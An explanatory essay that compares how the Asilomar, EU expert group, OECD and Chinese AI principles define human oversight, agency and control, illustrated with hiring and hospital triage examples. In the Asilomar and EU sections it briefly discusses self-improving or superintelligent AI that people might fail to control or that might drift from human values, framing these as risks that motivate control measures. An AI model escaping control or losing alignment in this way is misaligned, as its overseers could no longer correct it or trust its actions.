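# Human oversight in Chinese, EU, OECD and Asilomar AI principles

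## What AI principles are and what they mean by human oversight

AI principles are published lists of values or duties for the people who build, sell, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies, governments and international bodies have issued many of them since about 2017. The lists usually cover safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, and nearly all of them also include a principle about keeping people in control. The wording of that principle varies widely, and so does what a company would have to do to comply with it.

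A list like this, or principle set, has no legal force of its own, though conduct that breaches it may well break some other law. That makes principle sets fairly easy to issue, which probably helps explain why there are so many. Roger Clarke has catalogued 22, including the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and sets from a standards body, the European Parliament, professional societies and a Japanese ministry. He added eight documents on the ethics of information technology in general and in 2019 merged all 30 into a list of 50 principles. Companies joined in during 2018. According to the chronology in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), the head of the Chinese search company Baidu discussed his firm's principles in May of that year, Google published its own on 7 June and IBM followed in September.

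In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Thomas Burri traces AI principles back to robotics, for which a British group drafted principles in 2010. He finds that later sets followed in quick succession as AI technology advanced.

### Seven texts, 2017 to 2021

Seven texts matter most for a comparison of the research community, the EU, the OECD countries and China:

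- January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 principles from a conference that the institute, an American nonprofit, held at Asilomar in California. They have the form of an open letter, with 5,720 signatures so far. The web page bears the date 11 August 2017, but the conference took place early in January, according to a note of that month by CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that took part.
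- 8 April 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed, presented its ethics guidelines. The page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) files them as a report or study. Following them is voluntary.
- 22 May 2019. Ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is not legally binding. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles on 3 May 2024, so anyone who opens the official text today reads the 2024 wording.
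- 25 May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* have the endorsement of leading universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The drafters call them an initiative. Some chronologies give 28 May, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), which the state news agency ran on Sunday 26 May, puts the unveiling on the Saturday.
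- 9 June 2019. Trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019), a forum of large economies with China among its members, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and annexed a set of AI principles to their statement. They drew it from the OECD text and called it non-binding.
- 17 June 2019. China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued eight Governance Principles. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the text in English and the background: the Ministry of Science and Technology had set the committee up that March, with five academics and two company representatives. They are guidance from an expert committee, without the force of law.
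- 25 September 2021. The same committee issued 25 articles of Ethical Norms for organisations and individuals that manage, develop, supply or use AI. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, has a note pointing out that the document contains no means of enforcement and no punishments.

No one can enforce any of the seven in court, but they differ in who backs them. The signatories of the Asilomar letter speak only for themselves. The EU guidelines came from an expert group, and Nathalie Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such groups have no power to make binding rules. Smuha, who coordinated the group, reports that its members adopted the guidelines by consensus and that none of them used their right to dissent in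 writing.

More than 50 experts helped to scope the OECD principles, but national representatives negotiated the draft and ministers adopted it. *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* (Computer Law Review International, 2019) reported that the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries signed up. The number of adherents has since grown to 47. An OECD recommendation counts as a political commitment, which adherents expect one another to do their best to carry out.

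A ministry created the Chinese committee, but its members are academics and company executives. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also led the drafting of the Beijing principles. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, describes the 2019 Governance Principles as the most official statement of the country's approach up to that point.

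### What a text without legal force can do

Principles gain force mainly when legislators adopt them. Burri calls this norm diffusion. A norm takes shape outside formal treaty-making, spreads from country to country, and becomes binding when a parliament writes it into domestic law. For example, the recitals of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which explain the law's purposes, refer twice to the expert group. The common rules for high-risk systems should take the group's guidelines into account, according to the European Commission's *Recital 7*, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 27* names all seven of the group's principles, including human agency and oversight. Definitions spread as well, and the OECD lists the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definition of an AI system or its account of a system's lifecycle.

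China finalized a trial version of its rules for the ethics review of AI projects in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026). The earlier draft would have required follow-up reviews of approved projects, generally at least once a year. China, too, set out principles before procedures, though this order doesn't prove that the principles led to the procedures.

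Critics have the opposite worry, that companies and governments adopt ethical principles to avoid binding rules, which they call "ethics-washing." Smuha reports that many people who commented on the first draft of the EU guidelines raised a version of this concern. The experts responded by separating legal duties from ethical ones more clearly in the text, and in June 2019 they recommended that the EU consider binding obligations for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Smuha is defending work she coordinated, but later events in the EU support her, because binding law followed.

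The worry is stronger when a company writes its own principles. MERICS found in 2021 that few Chinese technology companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. The facial recognition company Megvii was an exception. It had an ethics committee to oversee its principles, although one of the listed members said he had never joined.

### Oversight, agency, control and controllability

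The seven texts repeatedly use four terms that people mix up in ordinary speech. To see how they differ, suppose a company receives 600 applications for ten jobs. Software scores the applications and ranks them, and a recruiter reads from the top and stops at number 60.

*Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, intervene in it or decide not to use it. For example, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants has some oversight if she can see why it put someone at number 312, move that person up the list, and get the company to drop the tool if it keeps making mistakes.

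In recent scholarship, human oversight requires more than a formal arrangement. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) puts interpretation between monitoring and intervention, so a recruiter, for example, has to be able to understand a score as well as see it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes oversight as deliberate and as one safety layer in a larger risk management system, because people watching a machine can't catch every risk.

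Rubber-stamping is the hardest case for any definition of oversight. If the recruiter clicks "approve" under 600 scores without reading them, she takes part in every decision without overseeing any. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) requires an overseer to be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. It does not require her to take part in each decision. The EU group used "oversight" more broadly in 2019, counting human involvement in each decision as one of its three forms.

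*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier research: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For the recruiter, this roughly means that she can change the outcome, knows enough about the applicant and the software to judge it, can still act on her own judgement at the 500th application, and wants to catch errors more than she wants to finish the pile. Training and working hours affect these as much as software does. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* likewise ties the quality of oversight to people's ability to notice when a situation calls for reflection or restraint.

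*Human agency* is the ability of people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, to make their own informed choices. If an applicant doesn't know that software ranked her, she can't object to the ranking or ask to be assessed another way. A company can support agency without oversight by telling applicants everything but never checking the scores. It can also audit its software every week and tell applicants nothing, which is oversight without agency.

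*Human control* is the broadest of the four terms. It means that people, not machines, hold the power to decide. It covers the recruiter who reads each file, and arguably also the director who bought the software, turned it on and never checked it, because both are people who made a decision.

*Controllability* (可控, *kekong*, in the Chinese texts) is a property of a system whose makers or operators can keep it within intended limits. The ranking software is controllable if, for example, engineers can stop it from using postcodes as a clue to income and it shuts down on command. It can be controllable while nobody is watching it. An attentive recruiter may also spot a mistake that the software gives her no way to correct. The word "controllable" doesn't specify who has control, which could be the developer, the employer or the state.

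### Four questions for every text

The terms for human oversight can mean different things, so a comparison has to look beyond the wording to what each clause would require. Four questions cover most of this comparison.

1. Who holds the control? It may be the developer, the organisation that uses the system, a trained member of staff, the person affected, a public authority, or simply "humans".
2. Over what do they hold it? A single decision, the working of the system, and the choice to use the system at all are different objects of control.
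3. By which power? Watching is weaker than overriding, which means replacing or cancelling a decision that the system has made. Refusing to deal with the system and shutting it down are further powers again.
4. Under what conditions? A power may apply at all times, or only to serious decisions, or only where it is technically feasible or suits the context.

Now take two invented clauses, each with the heading "human control", and apply them to the hiring software.

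| Question | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The company's management | A rejected applicant and a recruiter |
| Over what? | Use of the software | The individual rejection |
| By which power? | To approve, refuse or end its use | To request a new decision; to override the old one |
| Under what conditions? | Before purchase, then once a year | On request, within 30 days |

A company could satisfy either clause while breaching the other. Suppose the software has learned to mark down people with a gap in their employment history, and it rejects a woman who spent three years caring for a parent. Under clause A she can do nothing. Management approved the software in January and will review it again next January, and the company complies in the meantime. Under clause B she asks for a new decision, and a recruiter reads her file and puts her on the shortlist. But the other applicants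 with gaps, who didn't ask, stay rejected, and no one has a duty to notice the pattern or to stop using the software.

A clause on controllability would instead require the developer to build software that lets an engineer correct how it treats employment gaps. Other clauses would determine whether anyone at the hiring company finds the fault or has the authority to ask for the correction.

Principle sets are short, and their clauses often leave one or more of the four questions open. The organisation that builds or buys the system can then answer those questions as it chooses. For example, if a clause calls for human control but does not specify who should have it, a company that uses AI in hiring can appoint its own managers, and a rejected applicant has no grounds for complaint under that clause.

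## The Asilomar principles of 2017

The Asilomar principles are the oldest of the seven texts. Principle 16 of the 23, "Human Control", gives people a say over what they delegate to a machine but very little over what the machine does afterwards. Other principles fill part of that gap, and a few concern AI so capable that people might not be able to control it at all.

### How the conference produced 23 principles

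The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) gives the organisers' account of how they drafted the principles. Before the meeting, they reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, reduced the list to a draft set of principles, surveyed the attendees and revised the draft based on their replies.

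At Asilomar, small groups went through the new draft. They improved some principles, added several, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all attendees on every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the final 23 principles.

The 90% rule is a high bar, and the technology site Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. But the rule also favours wording that people can read in different ways, which may be one reason the principles give so little detail. The organisers' account gives no figures for individual principles or for the proposals that failed.

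### Who took part

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute's page on the conference, lists about 155 invited attendees. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and the academics Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom. The head of the American Civil Liberties Union, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also attended, as did Elon Musk, who was one of the sponsors.

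Chinese institutions were almost absent from the Asilomar conference. Of the people with biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), only Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, worked for a Chinese company, and none worked at a Chinese university or government body. Fuxin Li had a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences but taught at Oregon State University.

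Signing was much more open than drafting, since anyone could add their name online. In an earlier tally, the Future of Life Institute counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, so about a third of the signatories were from the field. The institute's totals are not broken down by country, so they don't show how much support the principles had in China.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), the main scholarly critique, objects that leading critics of the AI industry were missing from the conference, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker. Whittaker did attend, however. She has a biography in the attendee booklet and appears in the group photo. The others Blue and Hogan name do not appear in the organisers' records. Kate Crawford, another critic of the industry, spoke on a panel about AI and law.

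### Principle 16, word by word

Under principle 16, people should decide "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and any delegation should serve "human-chosen objectives".

*Whether* means that people may decide a machine shouldn't make a certain kind of decision at all. *How* covers the terms, such as which cases the machine handles and within what limits. *Delegate* implies that decisions belong to people, and that a machine makes them only because someone handed them over. The phrase about objectives lets people choose the goals and leaves open how to reach them. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, gives the example of a car. Most of us let software pick the route, but few would let it pick the destination.

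Principle 16 uses "should", which is weaker than the "must" in the principles on personal liberty, catastrophic risks and self-improving systems. It also doesn't specify which humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. For example, a company might use software to rank 600 applicants for ten jobs. Because its director chose to buy the software and filling the jobs is a human objective, the company complies with principle 16 before a recruiter reads any application, even though the applicants had no part in the choice.

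Principle 16 doesn't require anyone to check the scores, correct one or switch the software off after the purchase. The word *how* allows a company to delegate on the condition that a recruiter reviews every rejection, but doesn't oblige it to set that condition.

The psychologist Joshua Greene, who attended the conference, told Conn that it wasn't clear what would violate the principle, since humans create AI and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. He took the principle to mean that people should delegate decisions consciously. For example, the person in charge of a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, but should have decided to let the robot choose.

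Greene thought this would be much harder with flexible, open-ended systems, and asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that murder is off limits, because the employee already knows that, but a machine may not.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, gave Gizmodo an everyday example of why people should take care over what they delegate. After a mudslide, he sat in a traffic jam for an hour while Google Maps kept predicting a 48-minute trip. He eventually ignored the app and took a long detour, which saved him hours. He avoided the longer delay because he noticed the error and overrode the app, but principle 16 does not require people to do either.

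Requiring people to watch AI systems would not be enough either. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is a system that works 99% of the time with a person sitting beside it. He was referring to research on self-driving cars and similar systems, in which people stopped paying attention and then struggled to step in when something went wrong. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thought people had already given up control in areas such as stock trading, where they are too slow to follow events. He believed that people want to intervene only when a machine's decision differs from the one they would have made with enough time and information, and that nobody knows how to identify those cases reliably.

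Only one of the 23 principles provides for a human to check an AI system. Under principle 8, an autonomous system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit.

### Control after the decision to delegate

Principle 10, on value alignment, covers the period that principle 16 leaves open. Under it, designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure that what the systems aim at and do will match human values "throughout their operation." This is a guarantee about the machine and gives no one the power to intervene. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told the Future of Life Institute that the principle is needed because robots will optimise whatever people tell them to, not because they will revolt. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle to also cover systems that leave the final decision to a person, because that person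 also has to be sure that the machine is working towards the right ends.

Principle 11 calls for AI systems to be designed and operated in ways compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. It limits what people may choose. A company that knowingly buys hiring software biased against mothers satisfies principle 16, because humans made the choice, but that choice conflicts with principle 11.

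Under principle 17, on non-subversion, people who control highly advanced AI should use that power in ways that respect and improve "the social and civic processes on which the health of society depends." A government that used a perfectly obedient system to rig an election would be exercising human control in the sense of principle 16 but would breach principle 17. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin recalled the inventor Ray Kurzweil making a similar point at the conference, that even perfect AI would leave the social and political problem of preventing its abuse.

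### Systems that people may be unable to control

The last five principles are under a separate heading, "Longer-term Issues". Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities. Principles 20 and 21 call for planning in proportion to the stakes, and mention catastrophic and existential risks.

Principle 22 covers AI systems that copy themselves or recursively self-improve, meaning that they repeatedly improve their own design and their abilities may grow very quickly. Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", though the principle doesn't specify any. Under principle 23, superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization."

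In the hiring example, people could control the software but may not bother to. With a system vastly smarter than people, the worry is that they might try to control it and fail. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that she didn't know how people could trust such a system, since the usual methods of verification seem to stop working.

The conference programme had the same emphasis. One afternoon was about superintelligence, and a panel at the workshop beforehand debated whether self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Bostrom's talk was about how the "control problem" interacts with the "governance problem". The control problem is whether anyone can make a superintelligent system do what they intend, and the governance problem is roughly who gets to decide and for whose benefit.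 Principle 22 concerns control, while principles 17 and 23 mostly concern governance. Chinese drafters wrote similar long-term clauses in 2019.

### "Undirected" in Chinese

According to principle 1, the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence." In the Chinese version in a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute text on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, "undirected" becomes 不受(人类)控制, "not controlled (by humans)", and "beneficial" becomes "beneficial to humans". The brackets are the translator's.

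The English sentence is about the aim of research. Lin, for example, took it to mean that researchers should have a specific positive goal in mind. The Chinese sentence is about whether people control what the researchers build, so human control appears in the first principle instead of the sixteenth. Blue and Hogan, working from the English, also explain "undirected" as "uncontrolled", so the translator's reading is not unusual.

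Other principles changed as well:

- In principle 16 the delegation of decisions is gone. Humans choose how, and decide whether, to have AI systems accomplish goals that humans chose.
- In principle 17 the power of those who control AI becomes power that someone has granted to AI, and social and civic "processes" become "order" (秩序).
- In principle 8 the audit by a competent authority becomes acceptance by experts in the field.
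- Principle 19 comes close to reversing its meaning. The English warns against assuming a ceiling on AI's abilities because there is no consensus. The Chinese warns against assuming too high a ceiling, and adds that people don't yet agree on this.

The change to principle 17 matters most for human control, because what was a warning to powerful people is now about powerful machines. But the copy has no translator's name on it and several of the changes look like mistakes, so they are poor evidence of a Chinese position on AI.

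### Objections and replies

Critics complained first that the principles were vague. Blue and Hogan asked what a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers would be, and Lin, who signed, wanted a definition of "beneficial". Aguirre told Gizmodo that the word was deliberately broad: "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." Broad wording suits the organisers' aims of starting a discussion and setting "aspirational goals", but it is much less useful for showing that a company has broken principle 16.

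Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety, refused to sign the principles. He had attended the institute's 2015 conference but was not invited to this one. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argues that the principles require explanations only when AI has caused harm or taken part in a court's decision. It argues that the public needs to know what every advanced system is for and how it works, because these systems will affect people in ways too subtle for them to notice. Otherwise, the public has to trust a technological elite to settle the ambiguities, including whose values count when values conflict.

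Hibbard expected two replies. The first was that openness would help people with bad intentions. He answered that they would need data more than algorithms, and that governments could detect them gathering it. The second was that companies would lose their competitive advantage, but he thought the stakes outweighed that. His objection exposes a gap in the text, because people outside a company can hardly contest a system whose purpose they don't know.

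Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, disliked the implication in principle 19 that superhuman AI might be close. He told the Future of Life Institute that he worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Yampolskiy defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where the default is to prepare for the worst case. He argued that nothing is lost if the worst never comes. That reply does not address the objection, central to Blue and Hogan's critique, that speculation about the distant future draws attention away from surveillance, racism and other harms that researchers have already documented.

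The evidence is mixed on whether the Asilomar principles emphasize long-term concerns over present harms. Only two of the five main conference sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence, and 18 of the 23 principles are outside the longer-term section. But none of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination.

Blue and Hogan also object to the whole method. In 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, and the meeting became a model of scientific self-regulation. Paul Berg, who organised it, later warned that the model depends on publicly funded scientists and fails once corporate scientists dominate a field. Executives of the leading AI companies took part in the 2017 meeting.

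Lin's defence, in his interview with Conn, was that the people who build a technology are morally responsible for it and can't leave the ethics to lawyers and philosophers. That is a good reason to include developers, but it doesn't justify a process in which the 90% threshold measured agreement only among people the organisers had invited.

Discussing the principles' lack of legal force, Lin told Gizmodo that norms can work without law. He gave the example of the United States, which he said was following the treaty against landmines without having joined it. He was more pessimistic a few months later, when he told Conn that norms were much better than nothing, but that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they are the main line of defence.

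### From principles to a prohibition

The institute later made much stricter demands. In a March 2023 letter, it called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that this level of planning wasn't happening.

The Future of Life Institute released its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute lists more than 106,000 signatories.

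Principle 23 set conditions on the purpose of superintelligence, but developers could judge for themselves whether they met those conditions. Under the 2025 statement, nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it and the public, which was not represented at Asilomar, approves. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two prominent Chinese supporters of the statement, both from Tsinghua University: the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu.

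## The EU expert group's requirement of human agency and oversight

The EU's expert group built partly on the Asilomar principles. Its draft guidelines took their ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had compared the Asilomar principles with five other earlier documents. But the group also dealt at length with what people can do about a system once it is running, which the Asilomar text mostly leaves out. "Human agency and oversight" is the first of the seven requirements in its April 2019 guidelines.

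### From autonomy to oversight

The group drew four ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter, then turned those principles into requirements for AI systems. The principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) illustr、ates this reasoning with human dignity. Every person is valuable simply for being human, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. They can't choose well without enough information, so autonomy calls for informed consent.

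The 2019 guidelines similarly base oversight on autonomy. The group wrote that people who deal with AI should keep full self-determination, and that systems shouldn't deceive or manipulate them without justification. Any division of work between people and machines should therefore leave a "meaningful opportunity for human choice", which the group took to mean securing human oversight of the work.

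That last step is the weakest. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and a nurse can overrule it. The nurse keeps her autonomy at work, but the patient gains none, because either she or the software decides for him. Her oversight does give him some protection against mistakes. The group allowed for this by saying that oversight should also prevent "other adverse effects", but oversight can do so only if the overseers catch the mistakes.

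### Rights, agency and the option of a human

The first part of the requirement concerns fundamental rights. If a system could harm these rights, the organisation should carry out an impact assessment before development starts. The assessment should cover whether the risks can be reduced or justified as necessary in a democratic society to respect the rights of others. The organisation should also set up a way for outsiders to report problems later.

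For the hospital, this would mean asking at the outset whether the software might rank patients as less urgent because they speak little of the local language and struggle to describe their symptoms. This is a good time to ask because the hospital has not yet paid for the software or reorganised a department around it.

The assessment was voluntary, however. The digital rights organisation Access Now criticised the group's approach despite having a member in the group. In *Algorithmic accountability*, it warned that too much focus on ethics distracts from the goal of enforceable law. It argued that people can perhaps dismiss a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, while human rights must be respected in all circumstances.

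The second part, human agency, is about informed choice. Users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. The group also included the right in data protection law not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects.

Most of this part is about "users", and in the hospital the user is the nurse. The system also affects the patient, who may never see the screen. The group later separated the two roles more clearly, with "end-user" for the nurse and "subject" for the patient.

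The transparency requirement also includes a provision on agency. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should have the option of human contact instead "where needed to ensure compliance with fundamental rights." A patient who describes his chest pain to a chatbot at the hospital entrance could ask for a nurse. But the group did not settle who decides when a human is needed, so the hospital might conclude that the chatbot threatens nobody's rights and make the patient wait.

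### The three forms of oversight in one hospital

The third part is human oversight itself. The High-Level Expert Group on AI named three forms, and its revised checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), repeated the definitions almost word for word a year later.

To compare them, suppose 200 people a day arrive at the emergency department. The software reads each patient's symptoms and vital signs and assigns an urgency from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait for hours). A woman of 58 comes in with nausea and a sore jaw. She is having a heart attack without the usual chest pain, and the software gives her a 4.

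- *Human-in-the-loop* is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A triage nurse sees each score before it takes effect and can change it. If she recognises the symptoms, she makes the woman a 1.
- *Human-on-the-loop* is the capability to intervene while the system is being designed, and to monitor it in operation. Doctors help to choose the symptoms that the software weighs, and once a month a team compares its scores with the final diagnoses. The team may discover that the software underrates heart attacks in women and have it corrected. That helps the next patient but comes too late for this one.
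- *Human-in-command* is the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The medical director might decide that the software may rank sprains and cuts but not possible heart problems, or that the hospital shouldn't use it at all.

The guidelines don't require a hospital to use all three forms of oversight, though each catches different mistakes and a careful hospital would want them all. Under the guidelines, oversight "may be achieved" through mechanisms "such as" these three, so a hospital could choose just one or use a different mechanism.

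All three definitions also refer to a *capability*, so a nurse who could change the scores but approves them without checking still counts as a human in the loop.

The expert group lists the power to override a decision among the things that human-in-command "can include", along with deciding not to use the system and setting how much discretion staff have. This placement is slightly odd, since overriding a decision is the most obvious way to intervene in it and one would expect to find it under human-in-the-loop. It leaves the person in charge of the system, such as a director, to decide whether a nurse may overrule the software.

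### Where the group limited its own requirement

The group added to its definition of human-in-the-loop that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no examples, but a car's emergency braking system acts too fast for a person to approve each decision, and nobody wants to approve every decision a spam filter makes. Even in the hospital, two minutes of review for each of 200 patients would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of a nurse's time every day, leaving less time for the patients.

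The group proposed a trade-off instead of constant review. Other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance is required." For example, a hospital should test software more thoroughly if it ranks patients on its own at night than if a nurse confirms every score.

This trade-off between human oversight and testing is sensible, but the guidelines don't specify how much more testing makes up for less oversight. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, an assessment for the Freiburg think tank cep, approved of human oversight and of the power to override biased decisions. They objected that the group had not defined the appropriate level of discretion, and they found the guidelines as a whole too vague to implement directly. On safety, they warned that the lack of any standard encourages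 companies to play down their risks to meet their own minimal requirements. Companies could abuse the trade-off on oversight in the same way, since it also depends on how risky they think their systems are.

The clause on public authorities is firmer. It "must be ensured" that public enforcers can exercise oversight in line with their mandate. A health inspectorate, for example, would need access to the software's records to check whether the software has been placing women with heart attacks last in the queue. This clause is the only part of the oversight paragraph that gives a role to someone outside the organisation that makes or uses the system. But it creates no new powers, so it wouldn't strengthen an inspectorate's weak mandate.

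### What changed after the December 2018 draft

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission. The draft listed ten requirements alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. Human oversight appeared in brackets, as an explanation of "Governance of AI Autonomy", and respect for human autonomy was a separate requirement. The final text merged the two and listed the result first.

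The three forms of oversight are new in the final text. The draft had only a general provision that people should intervene more, or earlier, where a system has a greater effect on society.

The draft already included the trade-off between oversight and testing, but there the need for testing grew with the autonomy that people gave the system. In the final version, it grows as people become less able to oversee the system. The new wording is better because a system with little formal autonomy can still go without effective oversight in practice. The hospital software might only recommend a score, but it more or less makes the decision if the nurse has four seconds to look at each recommendation.

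In other ways the draft gave individuals more. It listed four rights for consumers and users of AI:

- to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making
- to know when they are interacting with AI
- to opt out
- to withdraw

A footnote added a right for workers to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate in their workplace. In the final text, the principle of autonomy does not list such rights, and the closest provision to an opt-out is a conditional option of human contact.

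The draft was also more definite about overriding the AI system. Under the draft, good governance included letting a user, particularly at work, "deviate from a path or decision chosen or recommended by the AI system." In the final text, this is one of several things human-in-command can include. A nurse whose hospital forbade her to change the scores would therefore have a much weaker argument under the final text than under the draft.

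The expert group's draft described its passage on longer-term concerns as "highly controversial" among the members and asked the public for input. The passage listed AI that might be conscious, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that this last kind might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The draft presented these possibilities as very unlikely from the perspective of 2018, but potentially very harmful.

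The final version shortens the passage, recommends assessing such concerns regularly, and moves the examples to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The Asilomar principles call for strict safety and control measures for self-improving AI, but the EU guidelines contain none. The three forms of oversight offer little help with such systems, because they depend on people understanding a system's behavior well enough to correct it.

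Everyone in the group adopted the text, but not everyone was happy with it. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, one member called the text a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. He also called the idea of "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy.

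### From guidelines to checklists

The last chapter of the guidelines is a list of questions that organisations can use to assess themselves. The draft included a preliminary version. The group tested the April 2019 version from June to December that year through questionnaires and 50 in-depth interviews with companies. It published the final version, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The questions on control changed with each version.

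| Topic | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | ALTAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Who in the organisation checks that people can govern the system? | Who is the "human in control", and when and with what tools can they intervene? | Which of the three forms of oversight applies? |
| Stopping | Is there a "stop button" for self-learning or autonomous systems? | Is there a stop button or safe way to abort, and does it stop everything, stop part, or hand over to a person? | Is there a stop button or safe way to abort? |
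| Over-reliance | No question | Are there safeguards against overreliance at work? | Are there procedures to keep end-users from over-relying on the system? |
| Training of overseers | No question under this heading | No question under this heading | Have the overseers had specific training? |

The question on training is an improvement, and so is a new one about detecting and responding to harm to "the end-user or subject", which includes the patient. But the 2020 list, ALTAI, omits the most useful questions from 2019. A hospital that had to name the human in control might discover that it had nobody on night shifts, whereas under ALTAI it can tick "human-in-the-loop" without naming anyone.

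The follow-up question about stopping, which the group dropped in 2020, was also useful. If the hospital switches off its triage software at 3 a.m., someone still has to decide the order in which to treat the 30 people in the waiting room. Whether a stop button makes them safer depends on whether a nurse is ready to take over.

ALTAI also moved several of the limits to its glossary. The caveat that constant intervention is often "neither possible nor desirable", the clause on public enforcers, and the trade-off between oversight and testing appear only there. Someone who works through the questions without looking up the terms would miss all three.

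ALTAI covers impact assessments in more detail than the guidelines do. It recommends that an organisation assess the effect on fundamental rights before starting the checklist, and it provides sample questions on discrimination, children's rights, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly.

ALTAI has no pass mark. Organisations can use the parts they find relevant and add others, and the members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI did not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

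### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A hospital could answer every question on the list well and still have a nurse who misses the woman with the heart attack. The best-known argument that this is the normal result comes from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise the discretion of the official who decides, and seven, including the expert group's guidelines, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

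Green regards these seven as the most demanding. They roughly agree that oversight is meaningful when the overseer can disagree with the machine, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of relying on the machine's advice. But none of them defines "meaningful" precisely, and Green argues that each of the three conditions either fails to improve decisions or is extremely hard to achieve.

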